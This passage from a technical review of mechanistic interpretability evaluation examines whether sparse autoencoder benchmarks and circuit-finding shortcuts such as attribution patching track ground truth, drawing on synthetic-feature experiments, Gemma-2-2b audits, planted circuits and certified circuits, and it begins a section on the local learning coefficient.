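Since the features are known, two truth scores are available. The first measures whether the latents point in the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the m pairs:

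MCC = (1/m) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ is the direction of latent j and dᵢ that of its partner. The name stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the quantity is a cosine similarity. The second score measures whether latents fire at the right times. Precision P is the share of a latent's firings in which its feature is present, recall R is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and

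F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

averaged over all latents. The two scores pick up different errors. In the golden retriever example, the faulty latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its feature, which lowers the MCC. The "dog" latent still points in exactly the right direction. But if a fifth of dog texts are about golden retrievers, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89.

No SAE design fully recovered the known features. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures of recovery, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly, and when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovery. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent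 features, which shows that the activations contained the information needed to identify them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails on data made of linear features is unlikely to work on a language model. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because synthetic data could also be harder than a language model's activations, for example if its features overlap more. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. They also note that their results match experience with language models, where Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relies on the SAEBench scores whose validity is in question.

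### Sparse probing, TPP and SCR

David Chanin's May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, covers six SAEBench scores and uses the synthetic data to check three of them.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept. For a question such as "is this text in French?", the procedure selects the k latents that best separate positive from negative examples, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new examples.

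Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether one concept can be removed without harming related ones. It trains a classifier for each of four professions, finds the N latents whose removal most damages one classifier, say the one for nurses, and sets those latents to zero. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.18.

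Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and everyone else is a man, a classifier trained to predict profession may be detecting gender instead. The procedure removes the N latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that the removal closes. If the biased classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased one gets 90%, the score is 0.5.

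For the synthetic versions, Chanin replaced the concepts with planted features or combinations of them, asking, for example, "is feature 1,347 firing?" He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each. He added three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. He also built an oracle whose latents are the first 4,096 planted features and always take the correct values.

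Lower-numbered features fire more often, so Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096. Better SAEs should score higher on questions about these features. The other 12,288 features are a negative control, because an SAE that doesn't track a feature shouldn't score highly on it.

### A fragment of a multitrait-multimethod matrix

The audit's main results are rank correlations between proxy and truth scores across the 35 trained SAEs:

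| Proxy and setting | MCC, covered features | MCC, uncovered features | F1, covered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | +0.76 | +0.23 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | +0.19 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined features | +0.87 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents (usual setting) | −0.03 | +0.42 | −0.69 |
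| TPP, 100 latents | +0.46 | +0.75 | −0.57 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | +0.71 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents (usual setting) | +0.65 | – | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents | −0.15 | – | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | – | −0.42 |

The first column tests convergent validity and the second tests discriminant validity. Sparse probing with one latent passes both. TPP at its usual setting fails both, because it is unrelated to the MCC on covered features and correlates with it on uncovered ones. Its correlation with F1 is −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fire at the right times tend to get lower TPP scores.

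At SCR's usual setting, the oracle scores below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though the results otherwise look acceptable. This is possibly because the oracle needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature. SCR removes ten, so the rest have to come from other features, and losing them may damage the classifier. This would also explain why the correlation with the MCC turns negative when SCR removes more latents. SCR has no uncovered version because rare features seldom fire together, which leaves too few examples.

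Sparse probing with 16 latents barely distinguishes between good SAEs on questions about single covered features. Nearly all trained SAEs exceed 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

Sparse probing's high correlations may partly reflect a shared method effect, since neither it nor the MCC penalises latents that fire too often. The probing classifier can learn a separate threshold for each latent, and the MCC compares only directions. F1 does penalise such latents, and sparse probing agrees less well with it. The 35 SAEs differ in how many latents they activate, so two scores that don't penalise excess firing could rank them similarly for that reason alone. The audit counts a proxy as successful if it tracks either truth score, which is generous when the two disagree.

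The table is only part of a full matrix. It has no separate truth score for uncovered features, and it omits the correlation between a proxy's scores on covered and uncovered features, which Campbell and Fiske's third criterion requires. It also leaves out three of the six scores. One is a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 data sets, for which the audit has no separate synthetic test. The other two can't be tested on synthetic activations. Automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires, needs real text. RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city (such as its country) without altering others, needs a real language model.

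### Changing the synthetic data

A proxy that works on one synthetic data set may fail on another, so Chanin trained new SAEs on three variants of the data. At SCR's usual setting, its correlation with the MCC was +0.30 when features fired half as often, −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often, and +0.90 when they varied more in strength.

The audit treats this range as a sign that SCR is fragile, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, and a few more swaps bring it close to zero. Each variant also used different SAEs, so chance could account for much of the spread. The original data provide stronger evidence of fragility, because SCR there depends on a setting unrelated to the SAE. Increasing the batch size used to train the classifier from 16 to 64 lowers SCR's correlation with the MCC from 0.79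 to 0.54 across all 39 SAEs, including the controls and the oracle.

The discriminant result for sparse probing doesn't carry over well to other settings. On uncovered features, the correlation for probing with 16 latents rose to 0.67 when strengths varied more and to 0.73 when features fired more often, again counting the controls and the oracle. Chanin's explanation is that a classifier can use latents for correlated features to detect a feature that fires often enough.

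TPP looks better on the variants when the controls and the oracle are included. It then correlates at 0.65 to 0.77 with the MCC on covered features and at −0.03 to 0.18 on uncovered ones, which is the right pattern. But among the five trained SAEs alone, the correlations on uncovered features are 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00. Adding a few extremely good and bad SAEs can thus make a proxy look valid even though it may not help in choosing between ordinary ones.

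### The same scores on Gemma-2-2b

The other half of the audit uses Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google. There are no planted features here, so Chanin tested properties that any good score should have, starting with repeatability. He scored one published SAE five times with different random seeds:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
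| Sparse probing on 113 data sets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 data sets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column, 3.93 times the standard deviation, is the gap that two SAEs scored once each must exceed for the difference to count as real at the 95% level. For TPP at its usual setting, this gap is larger than the score itself. Automated interpretability scores look stable here, but reseeding is a mild test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that repeated scores of this kind agreed poorly when the text corpus changed.

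Chanin also damaged a published SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that every latent still fired at the same times but wrote the wrong direction. The damaged SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the intact one, and both scored 0.790 on automated interpretability. Neither score uses the decoder. Sparse probing can therefore track the MCC, which is computed from the decoder alone, only because ordinary training shapes the encoder and decoder together. SCR and RAVEL easily detected the damage, with SCR falling from 0.208 to about zero. A score can therefore detect a broken SAE but still rank working ones poorly.

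Chanin followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. TPP rose when it removed 10 or fewer latents, but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell at its usual setting for both BatchTopK SAEs. He regards a falling score as a clear warning sign, since it implies that less training makes a better SAE. This assumes that longer training brings the latents closer to the true features, which nobody can check on Gemma. Longer training does improve reconstruction, but the Matching Pursuit results show that reconstruction can improve without the features improving.

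The weak agreement between scores was measured in small comparisons. The average correlations of 0.44 among very different SAEs and 0.08 among similar ones each come from ranking just four SAEs. For the similar ones, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three random seeds each, to separate real differences between variants from chance differences between training runs. The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these seven were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, two were versions of sparse probing on 113 data sets, and one was part of RAVEL. On nine scores, a different variant came first for each of the three seeds. Choosing at random would produce about 13 such scores, so this count can't show that those nine are worse than the rest. The changes in ranking do show that a single comparison of similar SAEs is weak evidence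 of which is better.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR and prefer sparse probing on many data sets. The case against TPP and SCR is strong because they fail in several unrelated ways. Sparse probing on many data sets is the most repeatable of the tested scores that go beyond reconstruction, but the case for it is less direct, because the evidence that probing scores track true features comes from a synthetic imitation of probing.

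### Good reconstruction, missing features

Reconstruction error was the most stable measure on Gemma, and researchers often report it first. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the features. The researchers planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs favourable conditions, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

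In one version of the data, all features fired equally often. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance in the activations and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, a few features fired often and most fired rarely. The same two designs explained 71% of the variance and recovered 297 (9%) and 225 (7%) of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

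The best reply to this result is in the paper's own appendix, where a plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all fired equally often and 43% when their frequencies varied. At least in the first case, the data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and the design or training of the other SAEs prevented their recovery. So the result doesn't support a general claim that SAEs can't find features. The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is narrower in the version listed for ICML, a machine-learning conference, than in the February preprint. It now reports the 7–9% recovery for three of four designs and concludes that strong reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

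The toy data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. To see whether this mattered, Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench too, this time averaging the best cosine similarities between true and learned features:

| Design | Variance explained, 20 active latents | Variance explained, 100 active latents | Average best similarity, 20 active latents | Average best similarity, 100 active latents |
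|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

They take this as confirmation, and it does show again that an SAE can explain 80% of the variance without finding most features. But the table also partly supports using reconstruction, because ranking the eight SAEs by variance explained gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Reconstruction alone would have been enough to pick the best of these SAEs. The same rule would have failed in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, where it would have selected Matching Pursuit.

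Matryoshka SAEs come last in Korznikov and colleagues' results but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's on the same benchmark. This may be because the two groups measure recovery somewhat differently, or because Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their own toy experiment. Even when researchers plant the true features themselves, they can't settle which SAE design is best from the scores alone, because the answer also depends on how they train the SAEs.

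### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also devised a test that needs no planted features. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B with part of each SAE frozen at random values or constrained to stay near them. They froze the decoder directions in one baseline and the encoder's in another. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. If a score measures what an SAE learns in training, these baselines should score much lower than fully trained SAEs.

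For a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's results suggest that much of an SAE's score on tests such as sparse probing and RAVEL doesn't depend on learning good directions. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The paper reports that baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, but these figures come from different baselines, and no single one matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder is close on sparse probing with one latent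 but far behind on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder shows the reverse pattern. In the revised paper's significance tests on layer 19, every frozen or soft-frozen version explains less variance than the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has almost no chance of being able to align exactly with a given feature, but it can still align partially. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, so the baseline's success is weaker evidence about the scores than the success of the fully frozen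 versions.

If a trained SAE scores no better than a random baseline, that is evidence against the score, but it doesn't show what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on toy data was an artefact because frozen TopK SAEs score about as well as trained ones on Gemma. But if the scores don't separate learned directions from random ones, they can't show that TopK failed to learn real features on Gemma. Automated interpretability scores seem to have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found similar scores for SAEs trained on networks with random weights and SAEs trained on trained networks.

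Another check that works without planted features is to train the same SAE twice and see which latents reappear. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of the latents in an SAE with 512 latents had a match in a second run, compared with only 55% in an SAE with 32,768. More training data helps up to a point. In experiments on GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that instability fell early in training and then levelled off above zero. A latent that appears in only one run is a doubtful candidate for a feature of the model. Even a latent that reliably reappears may be wrong, because every run may learn the same mixture of "dog" and "golden retriever" if that mixture lowers the loss.

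## Do circuit-finding shortcuts agree with exact interventions?

Circuits are easier to test than SAE features in one respect, because a researcher can change one component of a large model and measure exactly how the output responds. Large models have so many components that many circuit searches use a gradient-based estimate instead. Researchers can compare that estimate with the exact measurement in any model they have the compute to patch. It is harder to check whether either method finds the circuit.

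### Patching and its first-order shortcut

Activation patching needs two similar prompts with different answers. A common test, indirect object identification, asks a model to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. A third run uses the clean prompt again but overwrites one component's activation a with its value a′ from the corrupted run, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If L is the output measure, usually the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the component's effect is

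L(a′) − L(a)

This is the exact value of a defined quantity, although a different corrupted prompt or output measure would define a different one.

Testing n components on k pairs of prompts takes nk patched runs, plus two ordinary runs per pair. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), so testing them all on 100 pairs takes 15,600 patched runs. Researchers often want the effect of each edge, the connection from one component to another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 1.5 million edges in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At ten runs a second, patching each edge on 100 pairs would take almost half a year.

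Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by treating the output as a straight-line function of each activation. The Taylor expansion around the clean activation is

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a) + terms in (a′ − a)² and higher

where ∇L(a) is the gradient of L at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, so its estimate of the effect is (a′ − a) · ∇L(a). One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every activation at once. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts.

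Attribution patching can be badly wrong if the output is nonlinear between the original activation a and the patched activation a′. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patching lowers a from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. The sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −6 × 0.0025, or about −0.015. The component would look irrelevant even though patching it halves the output. Using the gradient at 0 instead would predict −1.5, which is three times too large.

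Attention creates this situation naturally. When a head chooses between two tokens, its weight on one of them is exactly a sigmoid of the difference between their attention scores, so a head that puts 99.8% of its attention on one token has a score difference of about 6. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) lists saturated attention as a known blind spot of attribution patching. Another blind spot is cancellation, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also mentions. If a component raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, the gradients along the two paths can nearly cancel, and a small error in either then dominates the estimate.

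Averaging the gradient along the way from a to a′ repairs the sigmoid example. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

L(a′) − L(a) = (a′ − a) × (average of L′ between a and a′)

The gradients at 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6 average 0.083, which gives the correct answer of −0.50. Integrated gradients and the circuit method EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) average gradients in this way. The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. The formula in Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the clean end of each step, and with five steps it would give −0.35 here. Averaging is also exact only if one activation moves while everything else upstream stays fixed. Doing that separately for every component would require the computation that the shortcut was meant to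 avoid, so practical versions move many activations together.

In a real model the agreement can be weak. Syed and colleagues compared the two measurements on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. A straight line through the scores explained only 27% of the variance, and its slope suggested that attribution patching overstated effects by about a factor of two. The largest errors came from edges where the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, the reverse of the sigmoid example. Unlike a constant overestimate, scatter this wide would change the ranking of edges.

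### Accurate effects and correct circuits

The same study found that attribution patching recovered known circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which patches edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold. They treated circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand as the ground truth. Attribution patching did better on two of three tasks, although it only roughly approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly.

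The result is less strange given that an estimate that agrees with exact patching of single components doesn't necessarily help recover the true circuit, or vice versa. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of exact patches to learn and remove the errors in the remaining estimates, but warns that even a low error on the effects of individual components does not imply that they work together as a faithful circuit.

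Backup components show why. Suppose heads A and B both supply the name "Mary", and the output is correct if at least one of them does. Patching either head alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the name, so both exact effects are zero. Yet a circuit with neither head fails. A perfect version of attribution patching would reproduce the two zeros and miss both heads. ACDC would delete whichever head it tested first, find that the other had become necessary, and keep it. Its circuit would work, but which head it contained would depend on the order of testing.

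Patching in the other direction, by restoring one clean activation in a corrupted run, would reveal both heads. But it would miss a pair of heads that only work together, since restoring one of them has no effect. Real models do contain backups. After an important head is removed, other heads increase their contribution, which researchers call the Hydra effect.

Which intervention a shortcut should match depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Sun defines a "soft circuit" as the list of effects of removing each edge separately, and studies whether this list stays similar across versions of a task. Agreement with single-edge patching is the right test of a shortcut for that purpose, but not for the claim that twenty heads together produce a behaviour.

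### Circuits that researchers planted

Circuits found by hand are an uncertain ground truth, because the people who found them with patching experiments may have missed parts. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known by construction. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. But compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each feature has its own direction.

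In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to carry out the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they swapped an activation between two inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalised any difference between the outputs. With this penalty alone, the transformer could do part of the computation in components outside the planned circuit, so they added a second penalty for any change in output when an outside component's activation was swapped. Training continued until the networks passed both kinds of test on all validation inputs.

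Gupta and colleagues compared circuit methods on 16 of the benchmark's 86 networks. ACDC recovered the planted edges significantly better than plain edge attribution patching (EAP). It also beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network, although the two had looked about equal on hand-found circuits. The researchers found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is equally good, but a test on only 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

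Plain EAP may have done poorly because of how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. As in the sigmoid example, a method that relies on one gradient then misses real effects. Plain EAP might do better on a language model with larger gradients. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmark is a worst case for interpretability methods, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large models.

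The planted circuits aren't a perfect ground truth either. Replacing activations with averages or with values from other inputs had an effect only inside these circuits, but replacing them with zeros also had an effect outside. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable because it puts a network in a state it doesn't normally enter.

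### What counts as truth in a language model?

Recent benchmarks use real language models, where there is no planted circuit to recover. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on four tasks and five models. Their test of circuits rewards faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact. Seth and colleagues write a common version of the score as

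F = (L_circuit − L_corrupt) / (L_clean − L_corrupt)

If the full model's output measure is 4 on clean prompts and −2 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75. Because a larger circuit usually scores higher, the benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and takes the area under the curve.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask performed best, and a variant of EAP-IG scored highest on average. They conclude that the field has made real progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a follow-up competition, reports further gains from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable. A separate part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests methods for locating a variable, such as the answer to a sub-question, inside an activation.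 On that part, SAE latents did no better than the model's raw neurons, which adds to the doubts about SAEs in the previous section.

These results show that gradient-based shortcuts can find small sets of edges that preserve behaviour in real models, but not that these are the edges the model normally relies on, because faithfulness is itself a proxy for that. The faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the replacement reversed the ranking of circuit methods, and *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's output.

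### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Faithfulness is normally an average over sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a stronger test, which requires a circuit to match its network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed tolerance over that region.

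They used a greedy search that starts from the whole network and deletes each component it can do without. One version checked each deletion on sampled images, while the other required a proof. Each version produced 100 circuits per data set, made of neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others:

| Data set | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
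|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Between 53.5% and 90.5% of the sampled circuits failed, even though the search had checked each deletion. Adding one to three components on average was enough to obtain circuits that held everywhere in the region. The main drawback was that finding these circuits took longer than the sampled search, which finished in less than half a second.

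Hadad and colleagues also let the replacement values vary over everything the network could produce for inputs in a region. In this test, circuits found with zeros as the replacement held in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with averages held in 33% to 63%. A circuit that passes with one fixed replacement may therefore pass only because of that choice.

A circuit can fail certification because of one unusual image, even if it matches the network on nearly all others, so failure isn't always serious. Most papers on language-model circuits claim only average agreement. But the results show that agreement on sampled inputs is weak evidence of agreement on nearby ones. Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, so the failure rate for circuits in those models is unknown.

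The proofs also bear on the four definitions of a minimal circuit. In Hadad and colleagues' six-node example, the network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 if exactly one of its inputs does. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Everything except the first node cancels, so the output is always x₂. The definitions, from weakest to strictest, give different answers:

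| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why it falls short of the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes | Node 6 is always 0 and can go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Nodes 2 and 3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 | Node 1 alone is a smaller circuit |
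| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 | – |

Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those nodes breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.

Greedy deletion from the whole network removes node 6 and then stops at these five nodes, although node 1 alone is faithful. This can happen because faithfulness in this network isn't monotonic. Adding node 2 to node 1 makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding node 3 makes it faithful again. If adding nodes to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, the same search would always end at a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds under a stricter test of faithfulness, in which a circuit must be certified for both its inputs and its replacement values, provided that the allowed replacements cover the inputs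 and can be freely combined.

### Many circuits with the same function

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes in the XOR network, 16 reproduce the output, and five of those are subset-minimal. Two of the five, {2, 4} and {3, 5}, have no node in common. A method that returned one of these pairs would score zero if the reference answer listed only the other.

In language models, too, circuits that differ in many of their edges can work on the same inputs. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so that after A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, the correct output was D. The tokens came from one of four frequency ranges or from a mixture, and three repetitions of each condition in each model gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency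 range shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined edges. Yet a circuit worked about as well on the inputs of another repetition as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models.

The circuits did share an important part. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a set of interchangeable circuits for one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the tests detected the difference. The conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so the tests could have missed differences at particular token positions or in individual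 features.

Seth and colleagues tested six circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 Small, using the task about Mary and John. EAP's circuit fully recovered the behaviour in a patching test, and its top-ranked heads included nine of the 15 identified in earlier work. CD-T's circuit scored 0.89 on that test and did better than EAP's on a second one, but its 15 top-ranked components included none of those 15 heads. The comparison is a little unfair because the faithfulness scores are for whole circuits, which also contain lower-ranked components.

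In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads in Pythia-6.9b. Amplifying either set raised the model's accuracy at closing four parentheses from 83% to about 100%. This shows that either set can correct the model's errors when amplified, but not that the unmodified model relies on both.

Low overlap with a reference circuit is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut. Low faithfulness is stronger evidence, and EAP-IG did badly on it when Makou and colleagues gave it the same number of edges as ACDC. In the largest model its circuits had an accuracy of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for ACDC, and even with five times as many edges they reached only 0.60. Which method comes out ahead depends heavily on the test:

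| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Recovery of circuits found by hand | EAP ahead of ACDC on two of three tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Recovery of planted circuits | ACDC ahead of EAP; no clear difference from EAP-IG |
| Seth and colleagues | Faithfulness with a fixed number of components | EAP and EAP-IG 1.00, ACDC 0.21 |
| Makou and colleagues | Accuracy with a fixed number of edges, four larger models | ACDC 0.88 to 0.96, EAP-IG 0.02 to 0.15 |

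Much of this variation looks like method variance, in the terms of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to their own protocol, which forced ACDC's edges to fit within a fixed number of components. Makou and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG's results suffer because it ranks edges independently and keeps the highest-ranked ones, which can leave disconnected pieces. ACDC avoids this by testing each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier deletions.

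How researchers keep or remove edges at test time can matter just as much. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the method rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Under that rule, a shortcut that selected the right components but the wrong edges could still score very well.

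Exact patching and its shortcut can also be used in sequence. Syed and colleagues first used attribution patching to discard most edges, then ran ACDC on the rest. On the Python task, this recovered the hand-found circuit better than attribution patching alone. Saturated components remain a risk, because ACDC can't restore an edge that attribution patching has discarded.

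## Does the local learning coefficient keep its meaning outside linear networks?

Researchers can measure the exact effect of patching one component in a large model, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC). For transformers, they rely on an estimator tested mainly on deep linear networks.

### Volume near a minimum

The LLC is the exponent λ in the volume V(ε) of low-loss weights around a solution w*, where ε is the tolerated rise in the loss L. The full formula for small ε also has a logarithmic factor:

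V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. The LLC is then roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights when the tolerated error is halved.

Two losses with two weights each show what the exponent captures. For x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the area of the cross is

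4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 but the cross by a factor of only about 7. Measuring the exponent from these two areas would give 0.43 for the cross instead of 0.5, because the logarithm still matters at these tolerances.

Half the number of parameters is 1 in both cases, so counting parameters doesn't distinguish the two losses. Parameter counting is based on the assumption that the data fix the value of every weight, but in the second loss either weight can take any value while the other is zero. Curvature also fails, because all second derivatives of x²y² are zero at the origin, as they would be if the loss were completely flat there. A solution is called degenerate if the weights can move away from it without changing the loss, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

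### Estimating the exponent by sampling

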